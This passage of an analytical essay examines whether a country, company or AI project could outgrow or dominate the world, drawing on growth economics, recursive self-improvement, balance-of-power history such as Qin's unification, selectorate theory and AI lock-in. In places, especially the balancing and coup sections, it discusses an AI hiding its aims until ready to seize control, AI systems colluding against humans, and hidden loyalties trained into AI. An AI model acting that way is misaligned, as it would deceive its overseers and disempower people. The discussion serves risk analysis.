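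British output grew by only 2 to 2.5 per cent a year in the mid-nineteenth century, so it took around 30 years to double. Rivals had decades to hire British mechanics, smuggle out machines and develop their own improvements. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s. Britain had used its lead to build a huge empire, but it never came close to producing half the world's output.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

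Tom Davidson considers whether AI could change this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He describes the piece as speculative. If AI and robots could do all the work that people do, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output. Davidson thinks this would make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise over time, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

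Davidson first considers trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded with one another and had equally good AI, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow that of the United States. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might reach this level, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

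That comparison is generous, because the eightfold rise took 400 years, from 1500 to 1900. The economist Angus Maddison estimates that Britain's share of world output rose only from about 3 per cent to 9 per cent between 1700 and 1870. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about half of the world total, which is at the threshold.

A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. For example, American chip companies depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch firm. Davidson replies that if a split in world trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If its output doubled every year, it would soon recover. But a leader that depended on foreign machines might lose a larger share of its output than its rivals did.

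Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader. They could take apart its chips and robots, and train their own AI on the answers its AI systems give to customers. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computing. Davidson says the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

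American companies would also have strong reasons to do business abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable sales and accept lower output for a while.

Copying might not speed up as much as invention does. If AI made invention 100 times faster but human engineers still took a year to copy a new machine, their copy would be as outdated as a century-old design is now. Followers with AI almost as good as the leader's could copy much faster. So a leader would probably have to keep both its best AI and the products that AI designed from its rivals.

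Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might do this. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. But a bloc of allies, like NATO, wouldn't be a singleton.

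Members of such a bloc might also fear that a smaller bloc would later form within it and outgrow them. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

Without new resources, the leader's growth would eventually slow, and other countries could catch up. The leader might make its advantage permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

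Davidson thinks it is conceivable but unlikely that one company could outgrow the world too. Suppose a company had the only advanced AI for nine months and owned $1 trillion worth of factories and machines, while everyone else owned $400 trillion worth. To overtake everyone else in those nine months, it would have to double its holdings every month. Davidson expected the first doubling after AGI to take about a year. He later added that this estimate was the wrong starting point, because AI might first improve its own software very quickly, which would make faster doubling more plausible. These calculations also leave out any military response from other countries.

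### Whether one AI project could pull away

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about AI risk, thought an AI project could win without owning much of the economy. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that a self-improving AI might leave humanity far behind before any other project could catch up. He pointed out that human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains and only three or four times as large, yet humans are vastly more powerful.

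Bostrom later expressed a similar idea as a formula, which Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, analyses. A system's intelligence I improves at the rate

dI/dt = O/R

where O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R is how hard it is to improve. If the system does much of this work itself, O rises with I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

Benthall objects that R may rise too, because a system will probably make the easiest improvements first. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear, with the same amount added each year. He also argues that a system can't keep getting better at prediction just by rewriting its own code, because at some point it will need faster hardware or more data.

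Neither exponential nor linear growth would necessarily let one project pull away. If two projects improve exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. If they improve linearly by the same amount each year, the ratio shrinks. Projects that start with scores of 15 and 10 and gain 10 points a year will score 115 and 110 after ten years. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding more agents and computing power leads to more waste and repetition.

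Hanson doubted that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could innovate faster than everyone else combined. He saw intelligence as a collection of many skills, each dependent on many specialised parts, so no single discovery could improve them all. A project that kept its discoveries secret would also lose the income from selling them. He said that someone in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" would be powerful and involve iron and coal might have imagined a blacksmith forging an "industry" and using it to rule the town, when real industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

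Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how AI would work. In 2014 Hanson thought that a system's overall design rarely made much difference, and that software might take centuries to match people. Since then, one general design, the transformer, has produced systems that can write, translate and program. But Hanson has been right about competition so far. Several companies have built such systems at enormous cost, often within months of each other, and sell access to them worldwide.

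### Whether a gradual takeoff could give a decisive lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2019 that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even if many companies developed AI gradually. He imagined a change like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could probably have conquered the world. For example, he expected that the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and technology projects often have leads that long.

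One critic replied that Germany's 1939 army, if sent back to 1910, would soon have run out of fuel because the world economy couldn't have supplied it. The critic also pointed out that the United States had roughly a 30-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan in 2001, but still suffered a political defeat. Another noted that an AI project with a budget of $1 billion a year was about 1/100,000 the size of the world economy. It would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world.

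Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that a project that refused to sell its technology would fall behind rivals that sold theirs and spent the money on computers. Kokotajlo answered that investors can support an unprofitable project for years. This is true today, but if the economy were growing extremely fast, investors who had stayed out of the boom might soon be too poor to match the rivals' spending.

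Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so it is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put it only about four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

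He compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks a lot.

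Kokotajlo therefore withdrew his main argument, though he didn't conclude that a decisive lead was impossible. He thought a company might gain one if it did 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also reported that Christiano agreed that a major country, but not a company, might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and trickery, without having to fight it.

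A reader asked whether the power to dominate others might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and that his model was crude. If military strength depends on how much better one side's weapons are, a lead of a few months could be decisive when progress is fast enough. But the leader would still have to build the weapons before its rivals caught up.

### How long leads in AI last

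So far, leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026). Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. These figures are for models, not companies, so the total includes any changes in which a company overtook its own best model.

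Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

This is good evidence that ideas about AI spread quickly now, but weaker evidence about what would happen if progress accelerated. If models improved ten times as fast and open models were still four months behind, the gap would be about 80 points. A company could also keep its best model for its own use, and then a public index wouldn't show how far ahead the company was.

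### Whether AI progress could sustain itself

Progress might accelerate if better AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says this is already happening at the company, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such a process would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. They describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research leads to better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

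(return to research) × (extra research from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

If the product is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, it gradually slows down.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, a model's score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 6.5 points. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive (1/6.5 is about 0.15). Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain per point has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

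At 9 per cent, the product is about 0.6, so a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would lead to roughly a further 0.6 per cent, then about 0.3 per cent, and so on until the effect died out.

The result depends on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the efficiency of the whole development process improves tenfold each year. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which AI would already have passed. But OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The productivity reports are also hard to interpret because engineers often estimate the gains themselves, but the reported gains are clearly rising.

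An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. AI can at most double the speed of software that already runs at half its maximum possible speed. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at running factories. Two of the paper's authors say in a note published by METR (2026) that the evidence for such bottlenecks isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

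Even a self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't necessarily put one developer far ahead. If new methods continued to reach rivals within months, every developer would speed up, though one with more computers might still gain from increasing returns to computing power. A company could try to keep the benefits to itself by using its best models only for its own research, but it would then have to persuade investors or a government to replace the income it gave up.

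## How rivals and the law hold back a rising power

A country or company that outgrows each of its rivals still has to deal with all of them together. Weaker states can form an alliance against the strongest one or build up their own armies, which political scientists call balancing. A government can break up a company. These limits on power could stop even an organisation that had no trouble managing its own growth.

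### Balance-of-power theory

The best-known modern version of the theory comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after its own survival. When one state becomes strong enough to threaten the rest, they form alliances (external balancing) or strengthen their own economies and armies (internal balancing), often by copying whatever made the leader strong. Waltz thought this would happen wherever states had no common ruler and wanted to survive.

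The theory's weakness is that a state can benefit from an alliance without joining it. Suppose five equally strong states face a conqueror, and any four together could stop it. Independence is worth 100 to each state, and a state that joins the alliance loses 30.

| Number of the other four that join | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −30 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 0 |
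| 4 | 70 | 100 |

A state gains by joining the alliance only if exactly three others join, so two outcomes are stable. Either four states fight and the fifth is protected without fighting, or no state fights and the conqueror takes everything. All five states want to survive in both cases, so that wish doesn't determine which outcome they get. The conqueror can also break up an alliance of four by offering one member something worth more than 70 to leave.

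Real states have other ways to avoid fighting a conqueror. They can declare neutrality, give in, or join the conqueror for a share of the winnings, which political scientists call bandwagoning. They may also disagree about which state is the main threat.

### How often balancing has failed

Political scientists developed balance-of-power theory mostly from the history of modern Europe, where no state ever conquered all the others. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested it on other systems of states in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), explains how they chose their cases. More European evidence could weaken the theory but couldn't show that it holds elsewhere, and in 2007 it was too early to tell whether other states would unite against the United States. The eight case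 studies therefore range from Assyria in 900 BCE to East Asia in 1900, and include ancient India, China, Greece, Rome and the Americas before 1800.

Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it aims to stop the state that might dominate the whole system. A state that allies with the strongest power against a troublesome neighbour is bandwagoning. In the cases they studied, one state came to dominate "over and over again". They still looked for signs of balancing, since the other states might have tried to resist and failed.

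These results are strong evidence against the idea that balancing always works. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviews four books on the subject and concludes that a balance isn't the normal condition of international politics. In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory*, Nexon says a weaker theory might survive, in which states feel pressure to balance but don't always produce a balance.

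Balancing fails so often that something else must help explain why nobody has conquered the world. Part of the answer is that these systems covered only a region. Kaufman and colleagues call a system dominated if one state controls most of it, and even Rome had independent neighbours, such as the Parthian Empire and the German tribes. An expanding empire also keeps meeting new opponents, because its pressure can lead tribes on its border to form states. Russia and later the United States entered the European system from outside and helped stop the strongest power of the day. Today all states belong to a single system, so no outside state could oppose a power that had defeated every alliance.

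The United States has been the strongest state since the Cold War ended, and the other great powers have not formed a military alliance against it. In 2000 Waltz called this "unnatural" and expected it to end. Some scholars argued that other governments were already resisting by milder, diplomatic means, but critics replied that this was ordinary disagreement. China's military build-up since then could be internal balancing, in which a state strengthens its own forces to counter a stronger one, although a country whose economy has grown as much as China's would probably spend more on its military anyway.

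### Distance and the cost of conquest

A state can also run out of strength before anyone unites against it. Kenneth Boulding gave the name "loss-of-strength gradient" to the rate at which a state's power declines with distance from home. In a simple version, state A has strength A at home, state B has strength B, and an army loses g units of strength for each kilometre it travels. If the two capitals are D kilometres apart, A can defeat B at home only if

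A − gD > B

Suppose state A has a strength of 100, state B has a strength of 60, and B's capital is 1,000 kilometres from A. If A's army loses 0.1 units of strength per kilometre, it will have none left when it reaches the capital. With better roads that cut the loss to 0.05, it would arrive with 50, which is still too little. At 0.03 it would arrive with 70 and win, even though neither state had become stronger at home. Distance barely weakens a computer virus, so it would hardly restrict a cyberattack, but it would still restrict anyone who needed to occupy the country afterwards.

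Robert Gilpin stated a general rule about the costs of conquest in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). As a state expands, each further conquest eventually costs more and brings in less, because distances grow and conquered people resist and have to be governed. The state should stop where the added cost equals the added benefit, and expanding further will weaken it. Coase's rule for firms has the same form. If each new province brought in $50 million a year, and holding the nth one cost n × $10 million, the fifth would add no net gain, just as the bicycle maker gains nothing by making its fifth part.

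The comparison with firms fails when the gain is taken by force. A firm has to offer the owners of a business enough to make them sell, so a purchase normally leaves both sides better off. A conqueror counts only his own costs. If a war costs him $10 million, brings him $20 million and destroys $80 million of other people's property, he still gains $10 million.

A conquest can also make the next one easier. A firm that buys a competitor pays roughly what it is worth, but a conqueror gets land, taxes and soldiers to use in the next war, and has one fewer enemy. Suppose a state with strength 30 attacks a series of neighbours, each with strength 20, and loses 6 in each war. If it can use half of each neighbour's strength, it gains a net 4 from each conquest and reaches 50 after five. If it can use only a tenth, it loses a net 4 each time, and after three conquests it is weaker than its next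 victim.

Under the first assumption, Gilpin's rule implies that a conqueror keeps expanding until it runs out of neighbours. How much it can extract from conquered countries therefore matters a great deal. Kaufman and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether conquest still pays in a modern economy, since some think holding a conquered country costs more than the country yields. If AI and robots could run captured factories and mines without the cooperation of local workers, conquest might pay better.

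### How Qin defeated its rivals

China went from a balance of power to rule by a single state in 221 BCE. Victoria Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compares this with Europe between 1495 and 1815, where states competed in a similar way but the balance of power survived.

For about three centuries, Chinese history fitted Waltz's theory well. An alliance led by the state of Qi stopped Chu's expansion in 656 BCE, and Jin stopped it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, overstretched itself, and fell to its neighbour Yue in 473. When Wei attacked two of its neighbours in the fourth century, Qi intervened and defeated it both times.

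Qin, in the far west, was one of the weaker powers until it began reforms in 356 BCE. It gave land to all registered men and taxed most of what they produced above subsistence. It also conscripted them, rewarding victories with land and honours and punishing deserters with torture or death. Officials chosen for ability replaced the nobility and governed each household directly. Other states had tried many of these measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

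Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved at least one great power. From 356 to 221 BCE it started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of those 51. Other states responded to its attacks as allies only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it didn't do enough damage to stop its rise.

The six other main states spent much of this time fighting one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. They wanted their neighbours' land, and Qin often attacked while they were busy. Qin also wasn't obviously the main threat. Qi was the leading power for decades, and Qin helped turn the other states' fear of domination against Qi. After an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BCE, Qin was clearly the most dangerous state, but by then most of its rivals were too weak to catch up.

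Qin was good at exploiting the free-rider problem. In 312 BCE, when Chu and Qi were allies and each was stronger than Qin, Qin's king offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li was about half a kilometre) to leave the alliance. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 li. Chu's king attacked Qin twice in anger and lost both times, and Qi did not help him. In 247 BCE an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance broke up.

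Distance didn't stop Qin either, because Qin took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next attack. It also killed captured soldiers in large numbers so that defeated states couldn't recover. By 257 BCE it held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states together could no longer match it. Qin conquered them one by one between 230 and 221 BCE. Since they already had officials who collected taxes and kept records, Qin could turn them into provinces quickly.

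### Why Europe stayed divided

Hui argues that Europe's would-be conquerors used poor methods. To fight each other, France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices. This raised money quickly but left them close to bankruptcy, with officials they couldn't control and soldiers who mutinied when their pay was late. Even when they won a war, they often couldn't hold what they had taken. European rulers lied and plotted, but they rarely broke agreements as openly as Qin did, and they didn't massacre defeated armies.

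After the revolution of 1789, France adopted conscription, direct rule and promotion by merit, and under Napoleon it nearly dominated the continent. Hui thinks it failed partly because it had started too late. Its reforms were so new that they alarmed everyone at once, whereas Qin had looked harmless for decades. The states Napoleon conquered were also harder to absorb because their administrations were weaker than those of the ancient Chinese states.

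A comparison of two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and Hui says the outcome in China may have been undecided until about 247 BCE. But the comparison does show that one state can defeat several others that have similar weapons and are determined to survive. Qin was able to win with somewhat better organisation and rivals who would take bribes. It didn't need a secret weapon or an economy larger than those of all its rivals combined.

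An empire can collapse even after its rivals have failed to balance against it. Once Qin had no rivals left, its emperor expanded into new frontiers and demanded more taxes and forced labour than people could bear. Rebellions brought the dynasty down in 206 BCE, only 15 years after it had united China, though the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire using the institutions Qin had left behind.

### The American nuclear monopoly

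The United States did not try to take control of the world during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, perhaps because it lacked the means, the will, or both.

The case that the United States lacked the means rests on the difficulty of occupation as well as the small size of the early arsenal. After destroying Soviet cities with bombs, the United States would have needed a huge army, far from home, to govern the country and make sure that nobody there rebuilt an army or developed a bomb. By Gilpin's rule, the cost could easily have exceeded any benefit.

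But a government that wanted to rule the world would at least have tried to keep its monopoly with the threat of bombing. The United States let it lapse, which suggests that the will was missing too. Lack of will is hard to separate from lack of ability, because leaders seldom attempt what they believe is impossible. A single case like this is therefore weak evidence both that a large technological lead can't be decisive and that whoever holds one will be restrained.

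The monopoly does show that the strongest state may face less resistance than Waltz's theory suggests. The Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb, but Western European countries joined an alliance with the United States in 1949. The political scientist Stephen Walt argues that states balance against threats more than against power alone, and these countries feared the Soviet army more than they feared the United States. The owner of a powerful AI system might likewise face little opposition as long as the owner seemed friendly, or friendlier than the alternative.

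### Companies and governments

A company usually faces a government far stronger than itself. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which dominated American oil refining. Standard Oil's competitors didn't have to form an alliance or risk their own money in a fight, because taxpayers already funded courts and police. The law avoids most of the free-rider problem that makes alliances between states unreliable. Very few companies, most notably the East India Company, have had armies that could resist a state.

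This limit works only while a government wants to use it. In the discussion of *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Shah expected laws against excessive corporate power to survive the arrival of advanced AI, while Dai expected competition between countries to weaken them. American law forbids mergers that may "substantially" lessen competition or "tend to create a monopoly", but Dai pointed out that it might not stop a merger between two companies that dominate different industries, because they don't compete with each other. Shah guessed that courts would follow the spirit of the law, but said he would want to ask a lawyer or a social scientist.

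Shah's main objection was still that inefficient countries don't disappear the way inefficient companies do. If a country refused to merge its industries under one AI, its leaders would see no sign today of how that would affect its influence in the distant future. He therefore thought Dai's prediction would come true only if governments considered the long-term effects of AI, noticed this argument, and trusted it enough to act.

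Dai admitted he had oversimplified. He now expected more immediate pressures to matter at first. Authoritarian governments would want more central control anyway, some countries have weak laws against monopoly, and leaders and voters want their country to be powerful and respected. Both accepted that military competition would also push countries to centralise.

Hui's two cases give some support to both arguments. European governments went on selling offices and hiring mercenaries long after the harm was clear, because to stop they would have had to repay the buyers and lenders. Bad institutions can therefore survive generations of war, as Shah's argument would suggest. But the Chinese states that reformed less thoroughly than Qin eventually disappeared. If AI made the gap between efficient and inefficient countries much larger, the inefficient ones might disappear in years instead of centuries.

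### When balancing would work against AI

If an AI system or its owner became strong enough to defy a government, other states would have to restrain it by balancing. That would work only if they recognised the danger in time, responded fast enough, and had the means to resist.

Qin's neighbours misjudged it for decades even though they could count its soldiers. An AI system's abilities are harder to observe, and a developer can keep its best system for internal use. A system with the goal of taking control would also have good reason to seem harmless until it was ready. Outsiders can easily see large data centres and judge how much computing power a developer has, but not what it has achieved with that power. If several AI projects looked equally dangerous, action against one might help another, as the defeat of Qi helped Qin.

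The time rivals have to respond depends on how quickly the leader grows. The table shows what happens if an AI project starts with 5 per cent of its rivals' combined strength, the rivals don't grow, and they need six months to notice the threat, agree on a plan and act.

| Time the project takes to double its strength | Strength after six months, compared with all rivals together |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 7% |
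| 3 months | 20% |
| 1 month | 320% |

In the first two cases, even a late response comes in time, but in the last one the project passes its rivals in a little over four months. Governments could respond faster by agreeing in advance what they would do, and AI could help them monitor one another, but talks between national leaders don't become a hundred times faster when machines do.

Rivals also need their own AI, close to the leader's in ability. If they rented it from the leader, they might lose access just when they needed it. A coalition's best member doesn't have to equal the leader as long as the members together are stronger than the leader, but extra members might add little if the leader's AI could outwit all of theirs. Competitors currently catch up within months, which makes balancing easier, but the same delay would matter much more if growth sped up.

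The number of capable rivals matters too. In the example with five states, a state fights when it knows that the alliance will fail without it. If only two or three countries had advanced AI, each would know that the others couldn't hold back the leader without its help, so it would be less tempted to leave the work to them. With fifty such countries, the leader could buy off many of them with cheap access to its technology, and each could assume that its own choice made no difference.

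An AI system may be unlike a hostile state such as Qin, which had borders and an army whose location its neighbours knew. Copies of a widely used AI might already be running companies and government offices in every country that would need to unite against it. Governments could shut down the computers on their own territory, which is easier than defeating an army, but each would face immediate disruption and might hope that others would act first.

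Even successful balancing might not protect people. In the eighteenth century, Prussia, Russia and Austria were rivals, and none was strong enough to dominate the others, but they still agreed to divide Poland between them. AI systems of similar strength might stop one another from ruling the world but still cooperate to take what belongs to humans.

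## Rulers and owners need other people's cooperation

A state that no alliance can defeat may still fail because its own people won't carry out its plans. No ruler can personally collect taxes, guard prisons and fly bombers. The people who do these things for him can refuse, leak his plans, quit or join a revolt.

In March 1920 the German politician Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers occupied Berlin with several thousand troops, and the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off the city's electricity and trains. He gave up within five days.

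The Berlin officials understood exactly what Kapp wanted, and he got almost nothing. This is different from inefficiency, where orders lose some of their meaning at each layer of a hierarchy and the leader gets less than he asked for. A perfectly efficient hierarchy could still fail the way Kapp's did, so the need for cooperation itself limits a leader's power.

Company boards also need their employees' cooperation. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days.

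Refusal seldom works unless many people refuse together. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him, and other officers led the same army into the city. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). About half of the mostly non-violent campaigns succeeded, twice the rate of the violent ones, and non-violent campaigns did better when soldiers and police changed sides. People may be more willing to protest peacefully against governments that are already weak, which would make non-violence look more effective than it is.

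The need for helpers also makes secrets hard to keep. If each member of a plot has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, a plot with 200 members has an 87 per cent chance of coming out within the year. With ten members, the chance is about 10 per cent.

### What loyalty costs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out a theory of how rulers keep their supporters in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the supporters he can't do without. The coalition may be half of the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred generals and party officials in a dictatorship.

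In a simplified version of their model, a ruler has $1 billion a year and needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000. A challenger tries to lure the supporters away by promising them the whole $1 billion in his first year, or $1 million each. After that, he will pay his coalition what the present ruler pays, but he can fill it with anyone from the selectorate. Someone who helps him into power therefore has only a 1 in 100 chance of staying in the coalition. If supporters look ten years ahead and the ruler pays each of them x a year, they will stay loyal as long as

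10x ≥ $1 million + 9 × (1/100) × x

The ruler has to pay each supporter about $101,000 a year, or $101 million in total, and he can spend the other $899 million as he likes. In general, with revenue R, a coalition of W people and a selectorate of S, loyalty costs him

R / (10 − 9W/S)

| Supporters needed | Selectorate | Yearly payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100,000 | $3,600 | $182 million |
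| 1,000 | 2,000 | $182,000 | $182 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | $101,000 | $101 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| None | – | – | 0 |

A ruler can pay supporters less when many other people could take their place, because they would risk a lot by changing sides. The size of the coalition also affects whether the ruler buys loyalty with cash or public services. Suppose clean water would cost $50 million a year and be worth $2,000 a year to each person. It would be worth only $2 million to a coalition of 1,000, so the ruler does better to hand out cash. If the coalition had 50,000 members, the water would be worth $100 million to them, and he would do better to supply it. This is the theory's explanation for why democracies provide more public services.

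Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results disappear with proper controls for how democratic a country is. So coalition size may not explain much beyond what political scientists already knew about democracy. In any case, having to pay a tenth of revenue wouldn't stop a would-be conqueror. Many dictators have kept their armies obedient for decades, and the need for loyal supporters has at most made conquest more expensive and riskier.

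The last two rows of the table matter most for AI. If machines let the ruler cut his coalition from 1,000 people to ten, he saves almost nothing, because a challenger can now promise each of the ten $100 million. He stops paying only when he needs nobody. In 1741 the philosopher David Hume made a similar point about Roman emperors, who could drive their unarmed subjects like animals but had to persuade their guards to follow them. Until now every ruler has needed guards he had to persuade.

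### Death, succession and drift

Even a ruler whom everyone obeys can rule for only a few decades. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives several reasons why the many emperors and dictators who wanted to keep their societies unchanged never managed to. They died, new generations with other values replaced their subjects, and no government could watch everything that went on. Droughts and other natural events also upset their plans, and other societies could always attack.

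Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and found that economic growth often changed afterwards, mainly in autocracies. Policies can change even more. Mao Zedong put China's farmers into collectives, but within a decade of his death in 1976 his successors had broken the collectives up. A ruler can try to prevent this by choosing a strong heir, but discontented officials can then rally around the heir while the ruler is still alive.

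If each new leader has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the founder's aims, the chance that those aims survive ten successions is about 35 per cent. An organisation's aims can also change without any quarrel over the succession. The March of Dimes began in 1938 as an American charity to fight polio. When vaccines had nearly eliminated the disease in the United States, the charity began working on birth defects instead of closing.

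### Whether AI could preserve an institution's goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this limit. They claim that an institution made up of AI systems could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. The institution stores its goals digitally, in many copies, and repairs any copy that changes.
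2. It also stores AI systems that understand what the founders meant, and consults them whenever the text is unclear.
3. AI systems do the work of officials, police and soldiers. Other systems check them, and the institution can replace any whose goals have shifted with a fresh copy of the original.
4. The institution is so much stronger than everyone else that nobody can overthrow it from outside.

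Arithmetic supports the first step. Suppose a stored document has a 1 per cent chance of damage each year. A single copy will probably not last a century. If the institution keeps eleven copies in different places and restores the majority version every year, the chance that most of them are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 2 billion. This assumes that no single cause, such as a traitor with access to every copy, can damage many at once.

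The second step is harder, because people can keep a text and change what it means. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection allowed racially segregated railway carriages, and in 1954 that the same words forbade segregated schools. A stored AI judge could say how the founders would have read the text. But a judge from 2040 would have to learn a century of history before it could settle a dispute in 2140, and doing so might change its views. An institution that never let its judges learn would stay the same but handle new situations badly.

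Robin Hanson objects to the whole idea in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that replies to a similar argument in the philosopher Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson says that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. Software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots". He also argues that immortality doesn't help anyone take over, because people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria have always had competitors.

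Hanson's examples are weaker evidence about an institution designed to prevent change. Firms and nations change largely because new people join them, and software rots mostly because the programs around it change while it stays the same. His objection to the fourth step is stronger. He thinks one power might be able to impose fixed values everywhere only if a single AI system suddenly got far ahead of everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen.

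Karnofsky agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. He suggests it might still end if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements in space were easier to defend than to attack. He says he is far from confident about any of this.

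Fixed goals would matter most after a takeover, but they could also help a slow one succeed. A company that needs 70 years of fast growth to own half the economy would go through perhaps ten chief executives, and any one of them might prefer to pay out the profits. A single AI system in charge the whole time might keep reinvesting them.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

A small group might not need decades if it could do without other people's cooperation now. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could make this possible. Anyone who has seized power in the past has needed many people to fight, govern and keep the economy going. If AI systems can do this work, those people lose their power to refuse. The report worries most about heads of state, military leaders and the heads of AI companies, and describes three dangers:

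- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. An army of robots wouldn't hesitate to fire on a crowd unless somebody had designed it to.
- Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that governments and armies later rely on. If those systems help to build the next generation, they might pass the loyalty on.
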